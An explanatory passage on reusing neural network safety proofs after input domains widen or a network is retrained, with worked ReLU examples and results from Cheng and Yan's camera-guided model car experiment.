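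In their example, two inputs range from −1 to 1. The first layer computes

n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2×x2), n2 = ReLU(−2×x1 + x2) and n3 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and a neuron in the second layer computes

n4 = ReLU(2×n1 + 2×n2 − n3).

Interval bounds limit n1 and n2 to at most 3 each, so n4 is at most 12, and the old proof shows that the output is safe for any n4 from 0 to 12. If both inputs can go up to 1.1, the interval bound on n4 rises to 12.4. But n1 and n2 cannot both be large at once, and an exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2. The original bound of 12 is loose enough to cover the new inputs, so the rest of the old proof still holds.

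A Lipschitz constant offers a quicker check when the domain grows only slightly. In another of Cheng and Yan's examples, every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one and the constant is 100, so the output can change by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The old outputs lay between 1 and 8, so the new ones must lie between −1 and 10. This is within the safe range of −10 to 10, so the network is also safe on the wider domain.

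After retraining, the verifier can check whether each new layer still maps the old proof's input set for that layer into its old output set. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. Suppose retraining changes the weight of n1 in n4 from 2 to 2.05 and the inputs again range from −1 to 1. The second layer fails the check on its own, because 2.05 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12.15 exceeds 12. Analysing the first two layers together gives an exact maximum of 6, so the later part of the proof still holds if the later layers pass their own checks. If the checks keep failing through the last layer, the verifier may have to start again.

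Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track using a camera. A monitor recorded neuron outputs outside the original range, and these defined the wider domain. Checking the wider domain took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent of the original verification time. Checking four retrained versions of the network took 4.19 to 37.52 per cent, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutional ones, because the verifiers of the time could not handle the whole network. Retraining left the convolutional weights fixed, so the input domain of the verified layers stayed the same.

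The true labels of a selected test set remain valid after retraining because they describe the inputs, not the network. A tester can therefore rerun the tests on the new network without relabeling the inputs.
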